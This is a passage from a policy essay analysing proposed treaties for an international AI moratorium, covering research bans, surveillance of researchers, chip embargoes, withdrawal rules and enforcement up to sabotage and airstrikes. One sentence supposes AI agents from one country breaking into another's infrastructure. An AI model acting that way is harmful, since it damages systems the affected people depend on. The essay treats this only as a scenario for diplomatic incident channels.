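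Article VIII of their agreement restricts research that would materially advance toward superintelligence or make cheating harder to detect. It lists:

- training methods for general-purpose AI that would make models significantly more capable or dramatically reduce the computation they need
- distributed training that would allow superintelligence to be built outside monitored sites, and methods designed to evade the caps
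- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

The restrictions on chip research exist because more efficient chips do the same work with less electricity, which makes a data center easier to hide. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate models or robots for specific tasks, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

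A division of the technical body would decide which restricted research is prohibited and which may continue under monitoring. States could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research. This would be much broader than a ban on running experiments, because a lecture or a blog post could also break the law.

The list of approved techniques for runs above 10²² FLOP enforces part of this. It covers everything from model design to data selection, so a new method would be illegal at that scale until the technical body approved it.

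Smaller runs are exempt, but researchers have developed many important methods with very little computation. Barnett studied the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, found that around half had taken fewer than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total. Eight H100s can do that much computation in about a day and a half (own calculation). A researcher could develop a forbidden method while staying well below the monitoring threshold, and inspectors could catch it only when someone used it in a larger run.

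The drafters hope for a narrow ban with negligible effects outside AI, but their commentary goes further than the treaty's list. They write that the prohibition must cover all research that might make AI more capable or cheaper to train, including better ways of running finished models. They also want the option of restricting other fields that look likely to lead to superintelligence, such as connectomics, the mapping of connections in the brain. A neuroscientist might therefore need to ask an AI regulator whether a project was legal.

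Governments have restricted research before. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private company. Courts have not settled whether this violates the constitutional right to free speech. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Scientists have also limited their own research. At a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, biologists adopted voluntary guidelines that ruled out certain dangerous experiments with DNA.

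Cryptography is probably the closest parallel to AI, since much of the knowledge was in private hands and anyone with a computer could use it. The United States controlled cryptographic techniques as munitions until 1996. Today strong encryption is standard on phones. The controls may have delayed its spread but did not prevent it. A delay would be less useful to people who think a single failure could be irreversible.

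### Finding out who is doing research

The drafters think a research ban is enforceable mainly because few people can advance the frontier. They put the number at thousands or tens of thousands, based on an estimate of roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies. They reached that estimate by adding up the contributors listed for six well-known AI models, which came to 2,708, and allowing for companies that publish no such lists. Only hundreds of people may be critical to building frontier models.

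Other definitions give much larger groups. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, around a million work for the main chip companies, and millions or tens of millions have some technical knowledge of AI. The low estimate is reasonable for the kind of research leading companies do now, but it is less reassuring about a different approach to AI that a few people using ordinary computers might develop.

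Under Article IX, each state would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighboring fields, explain the rules and punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and the technical body could monitor their employment and place auditors in high-risk organizations. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, is a precedent for following scientists' careers. It helped former Soviet nuclear scientists stay in peaceful work so that they would not help other countries build weapons. Paying AI researchers to do other work might similarly reduce the need to watch them.

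In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026), Aaron Scher catalogs 28 measures governments might use to check compliance, some of them ordinary police and intelligence work. He thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to find secret projects. As a model for rewarding informants, he points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

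Other measures against secret projects include sting operations, searches under warrant, and lie detectors. American intelligence agencies require polygraph tests for their staff, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable. Scher thinks even a weak signal could be worth following up, but that standard is risky if suspicion leads to searches or job loss.

Known AI companies would face different checks. An AI program could read all their code and alert inspectors only when it found a possible violation, so no foreign official would need to see the rest. Companies might register research plans in advance and submit results before publication. Employees might have to work on monitored devices, in some cases inside secure rooms without their phones. Inspectors could also test new models, because an unexplained improvement would suggest somebody had found a better method. Some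 of these checks are easy to evade. A competent state could get five employees to sign a false statement of compliance, and automated code review works only if inspectors can be sure the program was given all the code.

Scher guesses that criminalizing frontier research would reduce the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. He calls the figure speculative, and the outcome depends a good deal on how effort translates into progress. If effort fell to 10 percent and progress slowed in proportion, a threefold annual gain would shrink to about 12 percent a year, and the fall from 130 chips to one would take 44 years instead of 4.4 (arithmetic). But researchers duplicate one another's work, so losing nine-tenths of them might slow progress by less than nine-tenths. If progress depended on the square root of effort, the same fall would take 14 years, which is still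 a long delay but shorter than the 20-year halt in *A Narrow Path*.

Nobody has measured how well such a ban would work, and Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a question for future research. Secret state projects have the most protection from police and inspectors, so a ban might stop nearly all academics and companies while having much less effect on the programs that rival governments fear most.

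### When AI does the research

All these checks work best while research needs people. AI companies already report that AI speeds up their work, and Scher expects that by the time an agreement takes effect, AI systems will probably do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it. A secret project would then need only chips and a copy of a capable model, and would no longer have to recruit experts whose absence others might notice. Interviews and employment records would lose much of their value, and hidden data centers would become an even bigger problem.

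Better AI could also help improve algorithms faster. Tadepalli, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, models what happens when AI takes over more of the research while the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. In this model, progress can feed on itself only if AI learns to do more kinds of research task and also gets more done with each chip. Both the range of tasks and the output per chip must more than double each time the total research done so far doubles.

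Tadepalli uses past trends to estimate 3.45 doublings for the range of tasks and 1.07 for output per chip. The second estimate is barely above the threshold and could easily be wrong, since its 95 percent range runs from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress became self-sustaining in 49 percent of his simulations, including none of the fifth with the slowest gains in efficiency and 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

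The 49 percent estimate does not account for a moratorium. Tadepalli leaves out the computation needed to train new models and run experiments, which a cap would restrict directly. He also assumes a constant number of human researchers, while a research ban would remove most of them. Still, his results show why freezing the number of chips might not be enough if those chips could run AI researchers without limit.

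Scher suggests checking users' requests to models and the models' answers to detect forbidden research. AI companies already screen for other kinds of misuse this way. It would be much harder to prove to foreign inspectors that the screening covered everything, and users could disguise their requests. Another option is to make chips that run only approved models. The nearest precedent is copy protection on films and software, which has a poor record.

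A treaty could also try to stop developers from building models that can do AI research. Scher gives the example of limiting code to 5 percent of the training data and setting a maximum score on tests of AI research ability. But no one can currently establish the upper limit of what a model can do, so a low score would not prove that a model lacks the ability. The rule also would not address capable models that already existed when it took effect.

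He sees one advantage in automated research, which is that monitoring machines raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. This is only partly true, because people write many of the requests that the screening would examine, and they use the same models for medical questions, business plans and private messages.

### Surveillance and authoritarian control

A government that enforced these restrictions would track scientists, question them, read their code and punish some of them for publishing ideas. Penalties could include prison, and a footnote to the treaty draft suggests that states might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The government could also use these powers to silence critics or favor certain companies. Scher himself warns in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that, without safeguards, officials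 could misuse the measures for political repression and suppress legitimate research.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger but think the present course is far more dangerous. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, possibly permanently. They add that governments already conduct extensive surveillance, inspect nuclear facilities and restrict nuclear research. To prevent abuse, they suggest international control, narrowly defined powers and transparency.

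The comparison with a superintelligent dictatorship helps the drafters' case less than it seems to, because it assumes that somebody can make a superintelligence obey, and they think developers are not on track to do that. They consider extinction more likely than such a dictatorship, and preventing extinction is the real justification for the restrictions. Readers who agree may accept a good deal of surveillance to avoid it. Those who expect superintelligence to be distant or controllable would be giving up liberties now for protection they may never need.

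American controls on nuclear secrets are a limited precedent. They have raised constitutional questions that no court has settled, even in a country with independent courts and a free press. Under a global agreement, governments without such courts would also have to monitor their scientists, and could cite the treaty to justify it. The draft lets a researcher's home state oversee interviews to prevent misconduct by the interviewers, so a researcher who wanted to report that state would have to do so in front of its officials.

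Better drafting could remove some of these dangers. Articles VIII and IX give researchers no right to appeal to a court, and in an emergency the director-general could immediately widen the ban for thirty days. Scher's later paper contains stronger protections, under which an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, might have to approve searches, and automated reviews could keep most material away from human inspectors. These measures would make abuse harder in countries that respect the courts, but would do less where the government controls the police and can ignore an international judge.

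However, rejecting research restrictions might not reduce surveillance. If algorithms kept improving, enforcers of a lasting halt would have to look for ever smaller clusters, and eventually for single chips in offices and homes. Watching tens of thousands of researchers would be less intrusive than watching millions of computer owners. That advantage would be much smaller if enforcers had to watch everyone with some technical knowledge of AI, or if AI systems made human researchers unnecessary.

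Whether a moratorium needs to restrict research therefore depends on how long it must last. If efficiency triples each year, a government enforcing the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP could leave research unrestricted for roughly two years before a forbidden run would fit on 10,000 chips. That might be long enough to negotiate or to improve inspections. But Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, which would require either the research ban or a search of private computers.

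## Which states must take part, and what happens if one leaves

A halt would fail if a capable state stayed outside it, or joined and later left. The United States and China develop most frontier AI, so an agreement needs both, and Scher and colleagues think that the two together could bring in or restrain almost every other state. However, the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would leave members with working AI chips, and a member that left with a large data center on its territory could exceed the strictest cap within hours.

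### How much time a partial halt would buy

In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to reach the level where they stopped. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how far beyond that level superintelligence lies.

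The six-month estimate has held up well. A July workshop paper, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), puts the American lead over China at around seven months. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says that Chinese researchers have been very inventive with far less computing power, and that America's lead in AI tests and safeguards is "far from guaranteed".

The newsletter article *America First* raises the question of whether the United States needs China's agreement, on the grounds that only one country can produce a frontier model. But a lead of seven months allows only seven months of delay, whether the leader stops or slows down. If American developers stopped, China would catch up after seven months. If they worked at half speed, they would stay ahead for fourteen months but make only seven months' progress in that time, so the delay would be the same (own calculation).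 This assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and papers, an American pause would slow them too and lengthen the delay, but it would still be far shorter than the decades that Scher and colleagues think a halt might need.

The estimate of a couple of years for a joint halt is harder to update, because it depends on who else can get chips. Finke considers a scenario in which China and the NATO members sign, while some states outside the agreement keep a much smaller ability to develop frontier AI. Construction would not delay those states for long, since the fastest frontier data center so far took about four months to complete. A state that already had the chips might therefore need much less than two years to assemble the hardware, while one without a supplier could need much longer.

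### A council of two

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would control the agreement through a council that acts only by consensus, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. The council would appoint the technical body's director-general for four years, renewable once, and could recall them at any time. Council members would also fund the regular budget.

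Other states would have little formal power. They could propose amendments, the council could invite some of them to its debates, and all parties would meet every three years to review the agreement. But an amendment takes effect as soon as the council agrees, so a country could be bound by a new rule it never voted on. The treaty draft published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a council of fifteen states, which gives more governments a say but would probably slow decisions.

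The drafters favor a small council because they think the agreement must adapt quickly and can't work unless both leading powers take part. They leave room for other countries with military power or leverage over the chip supply, and expect countries such as the permanent members of the UN Security Council to join only if it serves their interests. The Netherlands would be an obvious candidate for a seat because the chip industry depends on ASML's machines.

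The mutual veto probably makes the agreement more acceptable to the United States and China, since neither could be outvoted. But either could block a penalty, just as it could block an inspection on its own soil, and the other would then have to act outside the council.

Taiwan needs a special arrangement because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but China regards it as Chinese territory and would not accept it signing as a separate state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's position under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan isn't a party to that treaty but considers itself bound by its principles, and it admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). For AI, Taiwan would declare that it follows the rules and open its plants to inspection.

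The chip industry makes Taiwan's status more awkward here than in the nuclear precedent. The draft presumes that members will refuse to sell AI chips and chipmaking machines to anyone outside the agreement, so Taiwan would need an exemption. If the exemption treated Taiwan like a member, each purchase of new machines would need the council's consent, giving China a veto over the growth of Taiwan's most important industry. President Xi Jinping warned President Trump at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 that relations could suffer if the United States did not "keep doing the right thing on Taiwan", according to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*.

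### Chips as reward and penalty

Other countries would have a strong material reason to join, because only members could own large AI clusters or the factories that supply them. Members would also need the technical body's permission to sell non-members any chip made with a 28-nanometer or finer process, which includes the main processors in modern phones and laptops. A country that stayed out could therefore have trouble buying ordinary electronics, even if it had no interest in building AI.

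Despite the penalty, non-parties could still rent AI chips in member countries over the internet. The drafters left this gap because inspectors would be monitoring those chips anyway. If more pressure were needed, the coalition could end that access too, or even stop non-parties from using AI models that run in member states. Reluctant governments might also face economic sanctions. Scher and colleagues expect most governments to join willingly once they understand the risks, and would offer them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

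American export controls on China show the effect and limits of denying chips to a major power. They have left Chinese developers with much less computing power, but only about seven months behind. Smugglers have brought chips in, and Chinese companies have used American chips in other countries' data centers. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department tried to stop that overseas use. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, its new rule requires licenses to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States.

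A treaty embargo would have a better chance of working than today's controls, because China would help enforce it and most of the remaining targets would have no advanced chip industry. If the United States or China stayed out, the embargo would probably work no better than today's controls, and would give that country another reason to build its own supply chain.

### Leaving with the chips

The drafters let members keep their chips because existing AI models are useful and inspectors can monitor the hardware that runs them. But this makes the breakout time short, because a state that wanted to leave could expel the inspectors and start training on machines that were already running.

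The table shows how soon a state could pass the lowest and highest proposed caps after breaking with the agreement. It assumes 100,000 H100s running at the same speed as in the earlier calculations. The construction times are Finke's figures of about four months for the fastest completed frontier data center and twelve months for the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one. The last row is Scher and colleagues' rough estimate for a world that has decommissioned its AI chips and the factories that make them.

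| What the state still has | Time before training can start | Passes 10²⁴ FLOP after | Passes 10²⁷ FLOP after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A running data center | None | 3 hours | Nearly 4 months |
| The same chips in storage | 4 to 12 months | 4 to 12 months | 8 to 16 months |
| No AI chips or chip factories | A decade or more | A decade or more | More than a decade |

If a state broke the compute cap, other governments would feel pressure to react as soon as training began, because they couldn't be sure how long it would take that state to build superintelligence. That might take much longer than breaking the cap, or need methods nobody has found.

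Limits on chip production would lengthen the warning time only slowly. The council could let factories replace worn-out chips and expand modestly, but prevent stockpiling. If each chip lasted five years and the world made only a million a year, the global stock would fall from 20 million to about 5 million over five years (own calculation), which is still fifty times the number in the table. A state that left would also escape the quota, so a factory that had been running at a tenth of its capacity could return to full output. To lengthen breakout time reliably, the council would have to limit the number of factories as well as their output.

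Decommissioning chips and factories would give much more warning, but people would lose most of the AI services they use now. Scher and colleagues judge that the extra warning does not clearly justify that loss if verification is strong and governments are willing to enforce the agreement, though they concede they may have weighed the two wrongly. I expect a government that doubts either condition to prefer a world with fewer chips.

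They also mention ways to keep the chips but make it harder to leave with them:

- The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters.
- New chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licenses.
- Members could put important data centers in third countries, which could seize or destroy the hardware if its owner withdrew.

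The draft does not require shutdown switches, licenses or moving data centers abroad. A shutdown switch would let a rival cripple part of a country's economy during an unrelated crisis. Switches and licenses both need hardware that a capable state can't tamper with. Moving data centers abroad avoids that problem, but the owners would have to trust the host country.

### The right to withdraw

The draft by Scher and colleagues lets a state leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, wording taken from older arms treaties. The state must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it would have no AI infrastructure, and other states could still use force if it tried to build superintelligence.

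These duties go beyond anything the drafters found in earlier treaties. They would be easy to enforce against a state that left for financial or political reasons. A state that left to build more powerful AI would have a strong reason to keep its chips, though its refusal to give them up would at least be a clear warning.

Finke recommends only four months' notice for withdrawal, for almost the opposite reason. In his scenario, a non-party that was far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data center. The fastest such project took about four months, so the parties need to be able to leave the agreement within that time to stay ahead. His notice period would be shorter than those in about 70% of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

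A longer notice period protects the states that stay, but a state that fears being overtaken is safer with a shorter one. Four months would be very little warning if the departing state kept its chips, since 100,000 H100s could exceed even the highest cap in about that time.

States might still be able to leave a treaty that had no withdrawal clause. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally bars parties from leaving such a treaty, but it lets them invoke an unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances as grounds for leaving. Finke thinks an outsider's realistic chance of overtaking them might qualify.

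An agreement can also end because its term runs out. Finke proposes a five-year term, during which a new organization would work out when it is safe to relax the cap. If the parties then couldn't agree on the organization's conditions, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. A fixed term might persuade hesitant governments to sign, but AI developers could spend the five years preparing to race when it ended. Scher and colleagues prefer an unlimited term. The halt would last until researchers have a long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) and governments can control misuse.

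Major powers have often left agreements that no longer suited them. The United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defenses in 2002 and from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and has left the Paris climate agreement twice. If the United States or China left a moratorium, the council would lose half its founding members. The draft does not suspend a council member's veto during its year of notice, so the departing power could apparently block decisions about dismantling its own chips.

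### The North Korean precedent

North Korea is the only state to have used the withdrawal clause of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gave notice in 1993 but reversed its decision before the notice period ended. In January 2003 it gave notice again, citing hostile American policy and a resolution by the IAEA. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea counted the time that had already passed in 1993 and declared that its withdrawal would take effect the next day.

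North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions. Many governments still don't recognize its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States considers the country in violation of the treaty. Neither the sanctions nor the legal dispute stopped the weapons program, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a reason not to rely on a notice period. It kept its nuclear facilities when it left, and other governments had more than three years to negotiate or apply pressure before its first test. If a country left a moratorium with its data centers intact, they might have only months to respond.

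The nuclear treaty's broader record is better. About 190 states belong to it, and only North Korea has left. Most countries also trade much more with the rest of the world than North Korea does, so sanctions and the loss of chips would hurt them more. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, and Israel is widely believed to have them. The treaty can survive a few such failures because a new nuclear state doesn't automatically destroy the others. The moratorium's drafters think a single superintelligence could, so they aim for universal coverage and need a better record than the nuclear treaty's.

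### Where governments stood in late 2026

Scher and colleagues describe a possible path to the agreement they propose. It begins with joint declarations, then adds secure communication channels, confidential exchanges about powerful AI systems and advance notice of large training runs. The United States and China would negotiate a cap only after these steps. By late 2026, the two governments had taken a few of the early ones.

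Pressure to slow down grew during the year. The letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July, discussed slowing AI progress so that alignment research could catch up. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, used the same phrase when it urged the United States and China to start creating that time at their September summit. Finke reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they also favored a slower pace, but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

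At the September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. If AI agents from one country broke into the other's infrastructure, for example, a hotline could help the first country's government show that the attack was not deliberate. But The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asked what would count as an incident and who would answer the calls. Trump also said that weekend that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

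On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it is much closer to corporate self-regulation than to a moratorium.

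The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's state news agency said Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control (cited in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described a broader agreement on AI safety, but "minimum guardrails" has no clear meaning until the governments define it.

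The summit produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, and the new American chip rule took effect the same day. China had threatened countermeasures. A moratorium would require the two countries to run a chip embargo together, but for now the United States is tightening one against China.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors could already make unapproved training runs extremely difficult to hide, but that political will is missing. That is plausible for large runs at known data centers, but less so for the small hidden clusters that could break the strictest cap. Before the Shenzhen summit, The Straits Times quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calling an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump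 and Xi expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Advance notice of large training runs would be a natural next step on the path that Scher and colleagues describe, and would not require either country to stop anything.

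## What happens when a violation is found

Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, a member suspected of cheating would have five days to explain itself. If the explanation was inadequate, the council could order an inspection, demand that the state give up its chips, or call for sanctions. Any member could also sabotage or bomb a facility, even in a country that never joined, without asking the council first. Such attacks have little support in international law unless the UN Security Council approves them.

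### From a question to a penalty

Under Article XI, a member that suspects another of a violation first sends it a formal request for clarification and informs the director-general and the council. The suspected member must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The drafters modeled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days. They halved the limit because AI develops quickly, and they think even five days may prove too long.

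If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can take it to the council. The council can share what it knows, have the technical body gather documents, hold closed technical sessions or approve a challenge inspection. The text sets no deadline for the council's decision. A single run at a large data center could pass the strictest cap within hours, and this process is far too slow to interrupt it, but the process might stop a project that needed months.

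At declared sites, inspectors have quicker options, such as having the chips switched off. The treaty draft published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also requires a state that discovers a run above the limit to report and halt it. The run may resume only with the international agency's approval. Miotti's treaty relies even more on governments acting at home. It would have each government regularly test its ability to stop a run before or just after it crosses the threshold, and to cut off outside access to a dangerous model.

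Once the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend force. The draft by Scher and colleagues doesn't match penalties to offenses, so the same list covers a secret training run and retaliation against a whistleblower. Either the United States or China could veto a penalty against itself, but under the earlier draft a simple majority of the council could overrule either country.

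Under both drafts, members are expected to try trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council before anyone uses force. Cutting off chips would hurt a member that depends on new supplies. The threat is weaker against a non-party, which the agreement already bars from buying AI chips. The coalition would have to threaten that country's wider trade or its access to rented chips instead.

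Scher and colleagues cite Iran as a precedent for sanctions. The Security Council imposed them over Iran's nuclear program and lifted most of them after Iran accepted limits in 2015. But that deal came more than eight years after the first sanctions. Sanctions that slow might work against a state that still has to build its own chip industry, but they would hardly work against one with a finished data center.

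Miotti's treaty has no clause on the use of force. Members would report to the Security Council anyone they suspect of building highly dangerous AI, and would investigate credible threats. They would settle disputes with each other about the treaty by negotiation or other peaceful means. The Security Council would have to decide on any stronger measure.

### Protective Actions

Article XII of the agreement by Scher and colleagues covers "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging AI development through cyber operations, seizing clusters, attacking AI hardware with military force, and physically disabling facilities that directly enable AI development. The earlier draft's version of the article is almost identical.

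Each member decides for itself whether to take a Protective Action. The council may recommend one, but the article does not require a member to wait for a recommendation or show the council its evidence beforehand. The member needs "credible evidence" that someone is conducting, or "imminently intends" to conduct, activities aimed at superintelligence in violation of the agreement's rules. The target may be another member, a state that has left, a state that never joined, or a private group.

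Several limits apply:

- The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. In "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", however, a state may skip sanctions and diplomacy.
- The attacker must minimize harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".
- Nobody may use the action as a pretext for taking territory or resources, changing a government or pursuing wider military aims.
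- The attacker must publish a statement that names the targets, explains the purpose and sets out the conditions for stopping.
- The action must end once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased, the target verifiably gives up or destroys the hardware, or the attacker itself decides that the threat has passed.

In return, the other members promise not to retaliate or treat a properly conducted action as aggression. The council reviews every action afterwards and can penalize an attacker that acted without good reason.

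A government could call almost any suspected training run time-sensitive, so the exception for urgent cases could leave the rule with almost no effect. The review is also weakest for the United States and China. The danger of abuse is greatest with them because they have the most military power, yet either could veto a finding against itself. The earlier draft has a better safeguard, because its council decides by majority and must report each action to a conference of all members.

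Scher and colleagues give two reasons for explicitly permitting the use of force, which similar agreements leave implicit. States are easier to deter if they know what to expect, and explicit permission lets the drafters attach limits. They concede that no agreement can stop a state from taking action it considers necessary for its own security. Article XI sets short deadlines to persuade states to wait for a ruling.

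Cyber sabotage would probably come before bombing, because it can damage equipment without killing anyone. The drafters' example is Stuxnet, a program that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010 and that the United States and Israel reportedly built together. Governments might turn to similar sabotage even without a moratorium. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarizes an argument by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that great powers will fear a rival's superintelligence enough to launch cyberattacks, or even physical strikes, on the rival's data centers.

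Secret sabotage is hard to reconcile with the duty to publish a statement. The draft lets an attacker delay the statement until "security permits", which could take years if the attacker wants to reuse the same method. Until then, the council might not know there was anything to review, and the target might not know why its machines were failing or what it had to do to make the attacks stop.

### The air-strike passage

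Yudkowsky had proposed using force two years before these drafts, in his March 2023 TIME essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*. He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with a falling ceiling on training compute and no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wrote that if he could write the law freely, he might exempt AIs trained only on problems in biology, but would drop the exemption if it complicated matters.

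If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, he wrote, states should fear a shooting war less than a violation of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that diplomacy should rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers should be willing to run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

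The passage is broader than Article XII in some ways. It sets no minimum size for the cluster, and it applies to construction even if no one has begun to train a model. It doesn't mention sanctions, a public statement or a later review. A newspaper-length essay had little room for these steps, but readers had to guess how much Yudkowsky took for granted.

Some of them concluded that he wanted nuclear strikes, though he had not proposed using nuclear weapons. Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, had some basis, since he had ranked the two dangers in that order. He soon explained on Twitter that the nuclear risk he meant was retaliation by the country whose data center had been hit. He supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first, and wanted allies to announce their intentions early so that nobody would start a war by misjudging them.

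Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), where he imagines that North Korea, with around 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data center. He would have diplomats warn North Korea that the site will be destroyed with conventional weapons unless it is shut down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, but thinks the risk should not prevent the strike. He also says critics misquote him as calling for "bombing datacenters", when he meant force by states to protect a ban that was already working.

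A reader commenting on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that in an earlier podcast Yudkowsky had imagined a treaty under which the United States and China would both use nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky had forgotten the remark. He withdrew it and apologized, saying he had been improvising and had never made it part of his proposal.

### Ordinary enforcement or something new

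Supporters say every binding rule ultimately rests on force. Shapira, who debated the passage with a critic, argues that violence as a last resort is standard for any strictly enforced policy, and that nobody gets hurt unless someone breaks the treaty. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic objected that attacking countries whether or not they have signed "is not a treaty enforcement mechanism". A defender compared the moratorium to the ban on biological weapons, arguing that other countries might well use force against a country that refused to sign that ban and then flagrantly disregarded it. The defender added that they would try diplomacy and sanctions first, and that smaller countries would probably give in.

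Another commenter, writing under a repost of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, knew of no treaty that authorizes force against a non-member unless that country attacks first. The commenter added that many experts had feared nuclear weapons would spread much further than they did, but governments never signed an agreement to bomb anyone they suspected of having a reactor.

The critics have the stronger argument about non-parties. Yudkowsky conceded on Twitter that most agreements bind only their signatories and that an alliance announcing such strikes would be extraordinary. He thought the danger justified it, and that no plan could work if every country had to agree. Even between members, Article XII goes further than the treaties it draws on. The Chemical Weapons Convention has its council take serious cases to the UN and doesn't invite members to attack one another.

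How much this matters depends on how great one thinks the danger is. One forum commenter thought the proposal made sense for someone more than 99 percent sure that AI will otherwise kill everyone, but called it insane at the odds below 20 percent that they considered realistic. That is too simple, because even a 10 percent chance of extinction might justify some risk of war. But justifying a particular strike also requires estimating how much it would reduce the danger, and a single data center might contribute very little to that danger.

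Yudkowsky distinguishes state force from violence by private individuals, which he rejects. He wrote the 2026 essay after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He argues that force by a well-run state is predictable and that people can avoid it by obeying the law, which isn't true of private violence. He also argues that private violence would not stop AI, because other researchers would replace anyone who was hurt, other companies would buy the chips, and the public would turn against the cause.

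Some LessWrong readers objected that states also use violence unpredictably. Others were uneasy that Yudkowsky put so much weight on whether violence works. According to one of them, when someone asked him whether terrorism would be worth it if it did work, he denied having said that it would and linked to his older essay arguing that among humans the ends don't justify the means.

### A 20,000-chip cluster outside the agreement

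Suppose satellite images and an informant reveal that a non-party state is building a cluster of 20,000 H100-equivalents. The cluster would draw about 20 MW, so the site is large enough for satellites to find. The state says it wants to run chatbots for its own citizens. The table shows how the agreement by Scher and colleagues would handle this case.

| Step | What the text settles | What it leaves open |
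|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The five-day procedure covers only members | The council may ask the state for information, but sets its own timetable |
| Inspection | Inspectors need the state's consent in practice | Whether a refusal counts as evidence |
| Order to halt | The council's powers over violators cover only members | What to offer the state if it stops |
| Sanctions | Members may not sell it AI chips without permission | Which other sanctions to impose, and for how long |
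| Sabotage or force | Any member may act on credible evidence | Whether this evidence is enough, and which means to use |
| Review | The council must examine the action | What happens if the attacker has a veto |

The state could also join, declare the cluster and admit inspectors, and then run its chatbots legally. If it refused, members would have more reason to suspect its motives, though it might simply not want American and Chinese inspectors in the country. Members would also have to find out where the 20,000 chips came from, since one of their companies may have supplied them.

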